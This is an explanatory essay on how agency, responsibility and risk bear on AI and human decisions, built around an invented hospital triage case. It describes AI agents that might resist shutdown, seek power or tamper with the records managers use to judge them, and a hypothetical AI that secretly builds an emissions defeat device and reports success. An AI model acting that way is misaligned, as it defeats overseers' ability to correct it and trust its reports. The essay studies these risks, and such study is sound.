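# Agency and responsibility in judging the risks of AI systems against those of human decisions

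## What agency, responsibility and risk mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that works out from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, a recommendation, text or a decision. This definition is close to the one in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Banks, carmakers and hospitals now use such systems to make decisions that people used to make. This may raise or lower the risk of harm, and researchers disagree about what they should study to judge the change. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use the words agency, responsibility and risk in different senses.

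An invented case helps keep the senses apart. Experienced nurses in a hospital's emergency department used to decide which patients a doctor would see first. The hospital buys an AI system from a software company to do this instead. A nurse at the front desk types in each patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the system puts the waiting list in order. The nurse can change the order but almost never does on a busy night. One evening a woman of 61 comes in with nausea and a sore jaw because she is having a heart attack. The system puts her nineteenth on the list, and she dies in the waiting room two hours later.

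The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds and trains the system. The hospital is the deployer, which runs the system as part of its own service, and the nurse at the desk is the user, who gives the system its immediate task.

### Risk

In everyday speech a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five more specialised meanings, among them the unwanted event itself, its cause, and its probability. The standard technical meaning in many disciplines, which came into risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, is an expected value:

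risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

The AI Act has a looser version of the same idea, in which risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

Suppose that 50,000 patients a year pass through the emergency department, and that when nurses ordered the queue, one patient in 20,000 died because of being put in the wrong place. That rate is the human baseline, the rate of harm when people make the same decisions in comparable conditions. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk is 2.5 deaths a year under the nurses and 2 under the AI system if its rate is one in 25,000. Neither figure depends on who or what ordered the queue, so a lottery with the same rate as the AI system would carry the same risk.

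This is useful because it puts a nurse, a machine and any mixture of the two on one scale, but it leaves a good deal out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick down on a person from a high building with throwing it down without checking whether anyone is below. The chance of a death could be the same in both cases if the first thrower has bad aim and the second throws onto a crowded pavement, yet most people would judge the two acts very differently. The encyclopedia therefore suggests looking at acts of taking and imposing risks, which have morally relevant features besides probability and severity: who contributes to the risk, in what way and with what intentions, and how the risk and the benefits are distributed among people.

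That last feature matters even to someone who doesn't care about intentions. By the formula, exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death is less risky than exposing a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each, because the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1. Many people would think it grossly unfair to choose the first option on that basis. In the same way, an AI system that made all its errors on women with unusual heart symptoms could be rated less risky than nurses who made slightly more errors but spread them over all patients.

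The hospital also knows the nurses' rate better than the system's. It can take the nurses' rate from years of records, but on the day it switches the system on, it has only an estimate from tests, like an engineer's estimate of how often a new type of component will fail. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available. Comparing 2.5 with 2 looks like a decision under risk, but at first it is mostly one under uncertainty.

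### Agency and moral agency

Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals, guided by some representation of how things are. It comes in kinds and degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, in a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent. This would include an acid acting on a metal. Philosophers usually reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, though theories differ on whether simpler creatures, without beliefs or desires, have a more basic form of agency.

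The nurses who used to order the queue had agency, because they wanted the sickest patients to go first, looked at the patients and acted on what they saw. It is less clear whether the AI system does. It scores patients to serve a goal that its developer chose, and does nothing between one patient and the next. A more autonomous product might be given the goal of keeping every wait under four hours, and then order blood tests, call in extra staff and send ambulances elsewhere, choosing and carrying out these steps with little supervision. The industry now commonly calls such a product an AI agent.

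Moral agency is the further capacity to understand and respond to moral reasons, and having it makes someone a fitting target of blame. Normal adults have this capacity, but philosophers generally think very young children and non-human animals lack it. A toddler in the waiting room who pulls over a drip stand to reach a toy is acting on a goal, but no sensible person would blame the toddler for the result.

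Even a capable adult can be good at pursuing goals but unable to see that his actions are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells the philosopher Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father. JoJo does exactly what he wants and is happy to be that sort of person. Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Other philosophers reply that people can be blamed for cruelty that expresses their own judgments, even if they cannot see that it is wrong. If Wolf is right, even great skill in pursuing goals does not by itself make anyone or anything blameworthy.

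Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take the standard view that AI systems lack moral agency. Some who hold this view say the systems lack sentience; others cite a lack of consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. A hospital, as an institution, does not obviously have these things either, yet people often blame hospitals. Porter and colleagues answer that an institution's moral agency is no more than the combined moral agency of its members, who can choose and understand. This lets them attribute moral agency to hospitals but not to AI systems. It also seems to imply that a hospital is not to blame if none of its managers, doctors or nurses did anything wrong.

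### Kinds of responsibility

"The hospital is responsible for her death" can mean several things, and arguments about AI often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsible". Porter and colleagues build on a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Accountability needs to be treated as a separate concept.

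**Causal responsibility** is having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the woman's case, four conditions were together enough for her to die: she had a heart attack, she was nineteenth on the list, the waiting room was full, and nobody was walking round to look at the patients. Without the nineteenth place, the other three would not have been enough, because a doctor would have reached her in time. The system's ranking is therefore a cause of her death. By the same test, so is the manager's decision to take the experienced nurses off the floor.

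A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may have had no reason to expect anything except a light. People confuse cause with blame so readily that NHS England, which oversees the health service there, has advised patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all. Porter and colleagues think this is a mistake, and their view is reasonable, because an investigator who cannot talk about causes cannot find out how a patient died.

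**Role responsibility** consists of the tasks and duties of a position. The AI system's task is to order the list. The nurse at the desk also has a task, but has moral and legal duties to the patients as well, which on the standard view no machine can have. A role can be unfair to the person in it. Porter and colleagues ask that a role be clearly defined, suited to the context, feasible in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A nurse told to "monitor the system" while admitting forty patients an hour has a role that fails at least two of these requirements.

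A person is **morally responsible** for an outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions, both found in Aristotle according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The control condition is that the person acted freely, without compulsion. The knowledge condition is that they knew what they were doing and what might result, or could reasonably have foreseen it.

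Both conditions can be hard to apply. Suppose the developer had sent the hospital a test report warning that the system did badly on heart attacks without chest pain, and the manager filed it unread and so did not know of the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a similar case, in which a gym employee mistakes the button that starts a treadmill for a light switch and so breaks a woman's arm, possibly after throwing away the operating booklet unread. Most philosophers hold that ignorance is no excuse, or only a partial one, when the person is to blame for being ignorant. Michael Zimmerman and others would blame the manager for not knowing only if the manager was aware of doing wrong when filing the report. This would excuse a great many careless people, which critics count against the view.

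Philosophers also dispute how exact the foresight must be. Some require that the person foresaw the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others require only that the person foresaw that someone might be harmed. Developers and deployers of AI generally know that their system will sometimes err, but rarely know whom the errors will affect or how, so the stricter requirement would clear most of them of responsibility and the looser one would not. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

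**Accountability** is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others and to face consequences for it. The hospital's chief executive must explain to the woman's family why the hospital bought the system, what tests it ran first and why nobody was watching the waiting room. This duty does not presuppose guilt, and the explanation may turn out to be a good one.

**Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty for harm. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a family that sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. An employer can also be liable for an employee's negligence, so the hospital might have to pay for the desk nurse's mistake even if no manager was at fault. The AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Porter and colleagues warn that people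 may then both blame and sue the nurse, who was closest to the death and is the easiest person to pursue, even though she had little control over the ranking and knew little about how the system produced it.

### Lists of AI risks that sort by who acts

Although the formula for risk has no place for an agent, people who draw up lists of AI risks usually put one in. The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere compiled from other people's lists. In its version of March 2026, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They classified each risk by three variables, as far as the original description allowed:

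| Variable | Values | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI system / human / other | 42% / 38% / 21% |
| Intent: whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal | intentional / unintentional / unclear | 35% / 35% / the rest |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | before deployment / after deployment / both or unclear | 13% / 62% / 25% |

The near-even split between AI systems and humans reflects only what the frameworks list. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, and a framework that divides one danger into ten sub-types adds ten entries to the count.

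The percentages also make the entity variable look firmer than it is. A coder would probably classify the death in the waiting room as caused by AI, unintentional, and after deployment. But the coder could just as accurately describe it as the result of a hospital's decision to remove its triage nurses, which would make the entity human. Slattery and colleagues concede that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the two interacting. They use the category "other" when the source described an interaction or left the cause unclear.

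In reports of actual harm, people are more often identified as the cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, has applied the same variables to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Its language-model classifier tagged about half of the incidents as intentional. The share attributed to humans rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while reports about tools for generating video, voices and images grew to around half the total. These figures are poor evidence of the true proportions because reporting is voluntary, and a faked video of a politician is far more likely to be reported than a badly ordered hospital queue.

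Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks more directly by who or what bears primary responsibility. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals, or using means, that its developers and users did not want. Their remaining category, systemic risk, covers threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems. It overlaps heavily with what other writers call structural risk, which arises from how many actors interact rather than from any one actor's fault. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many real risks combine these causes or fit none cleanly.

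Such lists rest on four views of how to judge the risk when a machine takes over a decision from a person. The first is that the danger comes from AI systems acting as agents, and grows with their ability to pursue goals that nobody wanted them to have. The second is that it comes from the people who build and use AI, who choose what the system does and must answer for it. The third, more sociological view is that it comes from groups and systems that no one controls, in which harm can follow even though every participant behaves acceptably. The fourth is that only results count, so the only relevant question is whether the machine does more or less harm than people making the same decisions.

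## The view that danger comes from AI systems acting as agents

When the hospital learns that its ranking system misses heart attacks, it can switch the system off the same afternoon. Patients may already have died because of the fault, but attempts to fix it don't make it worse. The more autonomous product, the AI agent with the goal of keeping every wait under four hours, could resist being switched off. If it models the hospital well enough to predict that managers sometimes switch systems off, and that waits would then grow longer, preventing the switch-off becomes another way to keep waits short.

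People who centre risk analysis on agency think the most important difference between hazards is whether they act as agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it is not trying to spread, let alone with more intelligence than the people containing it.

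An agent can also make the usual safety calculations unreliable. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. That figure assumes that nothing is looking for situations in which all three fail. An agent working against the safeguards may find a single way around all of them, and their past failure rates would then be of little use for predicting future failures.

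Carlsmith worries mainly about AI systems that seek power their designers never meant them to have. Flawed goals can also cause harm without leading a system to seek such power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town could die, but the system does not hack into extra computers to plan better or resist when engineers disconnect it, so the damage is limited by the power it already has.

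### Carlsmith's argument

The argument concerns systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models are accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings, for instance from having more computing power or stopping humans from turning it off.

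A system can have one of these three properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request need not be planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it may not have chosen its words to bring anything about. The hospital's ranking system has none of the three properties.

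Carlsmith then makes a six-step argument about what will happen by 2070, and gives each step a probability assuming the earlier steps hold. The last step concerns an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

| Premise | Probability (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
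| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
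| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. These numbers are now dated, and they were rough even when new, because putting low and high estimates into the same six steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. They still help show where the doubt lies. The first two premises were forecasts about whether people would be able to build such systems and would want to. A reader who now regards both as settled, and keeps the numbers for the other four, gets just under 10%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is then about whether the systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

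### Why power helps with almost any goal

Carlsmith expects AI agents to seek power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will all have reason to pursue them. An agent trying to shorten hospital waits could do more with a bigger budget, and so could one trying to lengthen them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, building on work by Stephen Omohundro, lists as examples staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and gaining resources. Each of these is a form of power or a way to get it.

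OpenAI produced a small example when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for controlling objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much these players planned, but expects more sophisticated systems to face the same incentives in the real world.

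Carlsmith argues that whether people seek power depends on how much effort it takes, in reply to the objection that most people don't spend their lives chasing it. Few people will devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

### Whether agents would seek power

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual statements of instrumental convergence combine claims that need separate support. Even if power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it. Carlsmith's conclusion requires the still stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank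 even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

A common defence of the strongest claim starts from misalignment. Developers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and a system can also learn the wrong goal even when the rewards are correct. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

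Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur, but thinks the argument needs much bigger ones. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to place far too little value on human control, or so much on something else that nothing could outweigh it. The experiments involved very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

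That test provides little evidence. A system that did seek power would have good reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes that such a system is unlikely to announce its plans. Understanding what people value is also different from acting on it. But he is right that a bucket over the head is far from disempowering humanity.

Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. The best-known theorems, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, compare the options that different actions leave open. In a toy version, an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or carry on and settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does best by carrying on. Turner and colleagues proved far more general versions of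 this result and concluded that agents would tend to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering anyone. The threat might also be very easy to remove, by replacing the single shutdown state with thirty harmless ones in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If every state is equally likely to be the best, the best one is now among those thirty in 30 cases out of 33, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. Anyone who doubts that a sophisticated agent would do this must also doubt that counting states predicts its behaviour.

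Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. A deeper problem is that real agents do not get their values at random. Thorstad, for example, would help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. There are many more possible crimes against her than kindnesses, but that does not make it a matter of luck that he is not a criminal.

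### When power would be worth seeking

The best reply to Thorstad's 2024 paper is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney works out where agents would seek power, rather than claiming that they would seek it everywhere. He measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can choose from, where a prospect gives each possible outcome a probability. He then proves that, on several natural measures, an agent about whose values we know nothing is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

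He also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of positions, because the choice between some positions depends on the agent's values. The proof works for any number of outcomes above two. In an example with four, an agent in position A can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers A, where it can rule the disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers B, where its chance of getting that outcome is one in two instead of one in three.

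An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome at will and so always get what it likes best. Every agent with preferences therefore has reason to want absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour well for an AI system with a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts much less for a system with many rivals of similar strength, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things the system values.

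Carlsmith reaches a similar position by another route. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague, because an agent with some reason to seek power may have better reasons not to. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She must weigh how satisfied she is with her present life (S), how much she wants the money (A), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved (I), and how bad it would be to fail (F). If p is her chance of success, a simple formula for the choice is that she steals when

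p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

With illustrative values of 10 for S, 40 for A, 15 for I and 50 for F, the left-hand side is −12.5 if she has an even chance of success, so she keeps doing her job. If she has a 99% chance, it is 24.25 and she steals the money, though her character has not changed.

An AI system that could take over the world very easily, in many different ways, would be in a more extreme version of the second situation. The risk of failure would give it little reason to hold back, and if its inhibitions ruled out some routes, it could take others. Even a slight preference for having taken over, rather than its best alternative, would then be enough for it to try.

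This does not fully answer Thorstad, who would leave the bank alone even if he were sure to get away with it. An employee whose dislike of stealing exceeded 30 in the formula would stay honest however likely he was to get away with the theft. An agent that valued human control for its own sake would also have little to gain by taking it away. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how reliably training can give AI systems such values, and a theorem about randomly chosen values cannot settle that question.

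Still, a risk assessor needs less than Thorstad asks for, because one sufficiently capable agent with the wrong values could cause a catastrophe, whatever a wide range of agents would do. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad shows that the case is unproven, not that the danger is small. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) conclude that when a harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, developers should not run the experiment until they have evaluated the risk. They also point to tests in which AI systems deceived people when deception served a goal. Those tests show agents using harmful means on a small scale, but not that they would go as far as Carlsmith fears.

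### Building AI without agency

If the danger comes from agency, one remedy is to build AI without it. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each very good at a narrow task, instead of one general agent. A hospital might use one service to read scans, another to forecast admissions and a third to draft rotas, and none of them would have goals for the hospital as a whole.

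Carlsmith uses the work of a chief executive to show how much such services could do. One system generates business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems aims to maximise the company's earnings, but together they form a system that does. People could keep some of the steps as a check, but as the other steps got faster, those people would slow the whole process down, and the company would be under pressure to automate their steps too.

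Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. The "Scientist AI" they propose would keep the intelligence but have as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen.

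They foresee three uses for the Scientist AI: helping human scientists, helping researchers to build more advanced AI safely, and guarding against AI agents. In the hospital, the four-hour agent might propose sending ambulances elsewhere. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause a patient's death, and the hospital's software would block the action if the probability exceeded a preset limit. Predictions can change events, as when a forecast sways an election. To prevent this, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist or had no influence.

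LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, presents a formal safety case for its design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper concerns "implicit agency", which is goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. Ordinary training can produce this by teaching a system to imitate people, including their drives, or by rewarding it for answers that users like. LawZero would instead train its predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and training penalises the inaccurate probabilities that this would require. Bengio's team derives from stated assumptions that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

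The result depends on those assumptions, which LawZero proposes to test by experiment. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. Such an agent would be easy to build. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a person could ask the system how to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again.

### The economic pressure towards agents

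The main difficulty with this remedy is that people want agents. A hospital has some use for a forecast of tonight's waiting times, but it would rather have shorter waits. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Carlsmith quotes, makes the same point about maps, saying that we want to be at our destination rather than get good advice about the route.

Developers may build agents even where customers would be happy with something else. Carlsmith compares this with a market in which flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so carpenters make tables from it even though nobody wants them to be flammable. Similarly, the cheapest way to build a system that can learn many jobs may be to train a planner with a broad understanding of the world. A system trained for something else, such as predicting text, could also learn to plan without its developers intending it.

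Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours AI systems that are more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars. A company that held back alone would lose business to its rivals without making the world much safer, so Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that a safer way to get many of the same benefits would make agreement easier.

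Carlsmith left a 20% chance that the second premise was false, mainly because people have often been wrong to assume that a machine must do a job the way humans do it. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. His doubts deserve some weight, but by July 2026 even LawZero was researching agentic extensions of its predictor. Non-agentic AI therefore looks more likely to serve as a check on agents than to replace them.

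### What a risk assessment would measure

On this view, an assessor would first ask what the system could do if it worked against the people in charge of it. For the four-hour agent, the assessor would find out which accounts and equipment it controls, whether it can give itself access to more, and whether it can alter the records managers use to judge it. The assessor would also measure how far ahead it plans. As Carlsmith points out, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from stolen computing power, while one told to grow a company over five years would have plenty.

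The assessor would next examine the system's motives, which are harder to measure. The assessor could set up tests in which tampering with the records or delaying a shutdown would shorten waits, and see whether the agent does either. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence if the agent could tell it was being tested. The assessor would also estimate the quantities in the employee's choice: how likely an attempt to gain power is to succeed, what the agent would lose by failing, and how well it could achieve its goals by behaving as intended.

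Finally, the assessor would ask whether the hospital could still stop the agent if its motives turned out to be bad. If not, patients' safety would depend on the agent's values alone, which nobody yet knows how to verify. The assessor would learn little from the number of patients harmed so far. By these measures, the assessor would judge the ranking system nearly harmless, although it contributed to a woman's death, and the four-hour agent the greater danger, even if it had never hurt anyone.

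## The view that danger comes from the people who build and use AI

The ranking system worked as usual on the night the woman died. People had made the choices that put her in danger. The developer chose which records to train the system on, a manager took the experienced nurses off the floor, and the hospital let one busy nurse admit patients and watch the list at the same time. People who see AI as an instrument think a risk assessment should examine choices like these rather than ask whether the system has goals of its own.

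*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, lists what people decide even when the software seems to be in charge. They choose the training data, the objective, the thresholds and the setting where the output is used. A ranking of patients has no effect until a hospital decides to treat them in that order.

Some defenders of this view go further and deny that AI systems are agents. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI is an agent and not a tool. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) replies that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, which machines cannot currently do. The hospital's four-hour agent doesn't meet this demanding definition, but it easily meets a looser one, by which an agent is anything that acts on the world in pursuit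 of goals. The instrument view is stronger if it doesn't depend on how "agent" is defined. Its defenders can grant that some machines pursue goals and still hold that the choices worth examining are those of the people who built and deployed them.

Calling AI a tool also does not mean that only its users are responsible. In a June 2025 message, Pope Leo XIV said that much of a tool's ethical force comes from the intentions of the people who use it (Vatican, 2025). Taken alone, this remark would suit a developer who wanted to blame the hospital. Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (Vatican, 2026) adds that a tool already embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. If the ranking system gives points for chest pain but none for a sore jaw, its developer has put some women further down the queue before any hospital buys it.

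### The Volkswagen fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect an emissions test. During a test it adjusted the valves and catalytic converters to keep emissions low. On the road it switched this equipment off, and emissions rose to up to 40 times the legal limit.

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) use the case to separate two kinds of agency. The software had causal agency, meaning only that it made a difference to what happened. The managers and engineers had intentional agency, because they acted on intentions. Neither kind is enough to explain the fraud, since the cars would have failed the test without the software, and nobody would have written the software without the people's aims.

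Johnson and Verdicchio therefore describe the fraud as the joint work of three parties, which they call triadic agency. A user wants something done, a designer makes an artefact to do it, and the artefact has the necessary effect. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, which here was Volkswagen's top management, not the drivers. Management wanted cars that performed well and passed the test, and the engineers built the device that seemed to deliver both.

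Management claimed that the engineers acted alone after realising that the engines would never meet the standard without expensive improvements. Even if that is true, management set both goals and, on this account, ran a company where engineers were afraid to report that the goals were out of reach. An inspector who read the code would have found the cheat but not learned that fear had led to it, and engineers who were still afraid and still had an impossible target might have cheated another way.

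Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces the engineers with an advanced AI system and tells it to pass the EPA test without making the car more expensive. The system reports success. Later the EPA finds that the AI system has written another defeat device, which no person had requested or known about.

In their view, the AI system can be neither malicious nor negligent, because it has only causal agency. They look instead at what management was thinking when it gave the system the task, and then at the people who built the system. Management may have asked for a system that solved problems whether or not the solutions were legal. Or it may have asked for legal solutions only, and the software engineers ignored the instruction. The engineers may also have failed to ask whether anyone would use the system where legal limits applied. Who was at fault, and how badly, depends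 on which of these happened.

If an AI system someday sets its own goals and builds its own tools, Johnson and Verdicchio would trace responsibility back to people who had delegated something to a machine. They admit that a long chain of machines could make this difficult, but think that people who had set no adequate limits could still be found negligent.

Their reason for holding only people responsible is practical. Holding someone responsible is a way to get them to behave well, so responsibility should fall on whoever can make harm less likely. Training changes the behaviour of AI systems too, but somebody has to do the training, and the threat of a penalty gives the company a reason to do it properly. This argument doesn't depend on their more doubtful claim that software cannot have intentions. They concede that they have no decisive evidence against the theory that mental states are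 computations.

### Judging conduct instead of intentions

Johnson and Verdicchio's account still requires finding out what somebody was thinking, which can be hopeless in a company where hundreds of people each made a small part of the product. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want the law to rely much less on what people were thinking.

In many areas of law, a person is liable only if they had a certain state of mind, called mens rea, or a guilty mind. An AI program doesn't have intentions the way people do, so a company might escape liability by giving a program work that its employees used to do. Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, would close this possible loophole with two techniques that courts already use.

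One technique is to ascribe an intention. If a man throws a brick into a packed crowd, a court can treat him as having meant to hurt someone, whatever he says he wanted, because injury was practically certain. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other technique is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. A driver who hits a cyclist because he was not looking is liable even if he meant no harm.

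A program can't pay damages or reform itself, so we must identify the people the standard applies to. Here Ayres and Balkin use "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, and for training or supervising the employee badly. Ayres and Balkin would treat people who use AI programs similarly, and would add a duty for those who host a program for others to use. The standard of care would depend on the job. If a human adviser would owe clients the highest level of care, a company that replaced the adviser with a program would owe them the same.

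They work through an example about defamation. Someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and it produces a list of invented ones, complete with dates. If the person is a public figure, US law would normally require proof of "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It makes no sense to look for malice in the model. Ayres and Balkin also reject a comparison with a careless journalist, because a model does not check sources before it answers. They compare it with a badly designed product, which directs attention to the following people:

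| Person or company judged | Conduct a court would examine |
|---|---|
| Designer | Choice of training data, filters, testing, updates, warnings, and precautions against foreseeable misuse |
| Host | Whether it made the program reasonably safe for ordinary use |
| User who publishes the answer | How the user worded the request and whether they checked the result |

A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design. Because the user is human and has intentions, the ordinary law of defamation mostly applies to them. Someone who writes a prompt to get damaging material about a politician, whether or not it is true, would count as acting with actual malice.

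Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's state of mind partly to protect their freedom. If every honest mistake about a politician could lead to a lawsuit, people would say less. A program has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear, but the companies that run programs do fear lawsuits. A developer that had to pay for careless falsehoods about politicians might stop its model from discussing politicians at all, and readers would lose true information as well. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't protect deliberate lies just because some listeners want to hear them. They are right, but this doesn't settle how far the law should protect readers' access to answers that are merely unreliable.

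For copyright, they propose that courts judge a company's precautions as a whole, much as a risk assessor would. A model can generate an endless supply of new works, so comparing each one with older works would never end. A company could claim fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying, if it had taken reasonable steps such as filtering out answers that reproduce long stretches of the model's training data.

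The same approach would help the woman's family, because they would not need to show that anyone knew she was in danger. They could ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested the system on heart attacks without chest pain, and whether a reasonable hospital would have kept a nurse walking round the waiting room. Ayres and Balkin would also judge the choice to use AI, so the family could ask whether the hospital should have bought the system at all.

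### Catastrophe without agency

Faulty cars and false accusations do limited damage, but people could threaten humanity with an AI system that is not an agent. A reader of Carlsmith might accept everything so far and still doubt this, but the machine need not have all three of the properties in his argument. It could supply the advanced capability while a person supplies the planning and the strategic awareness.

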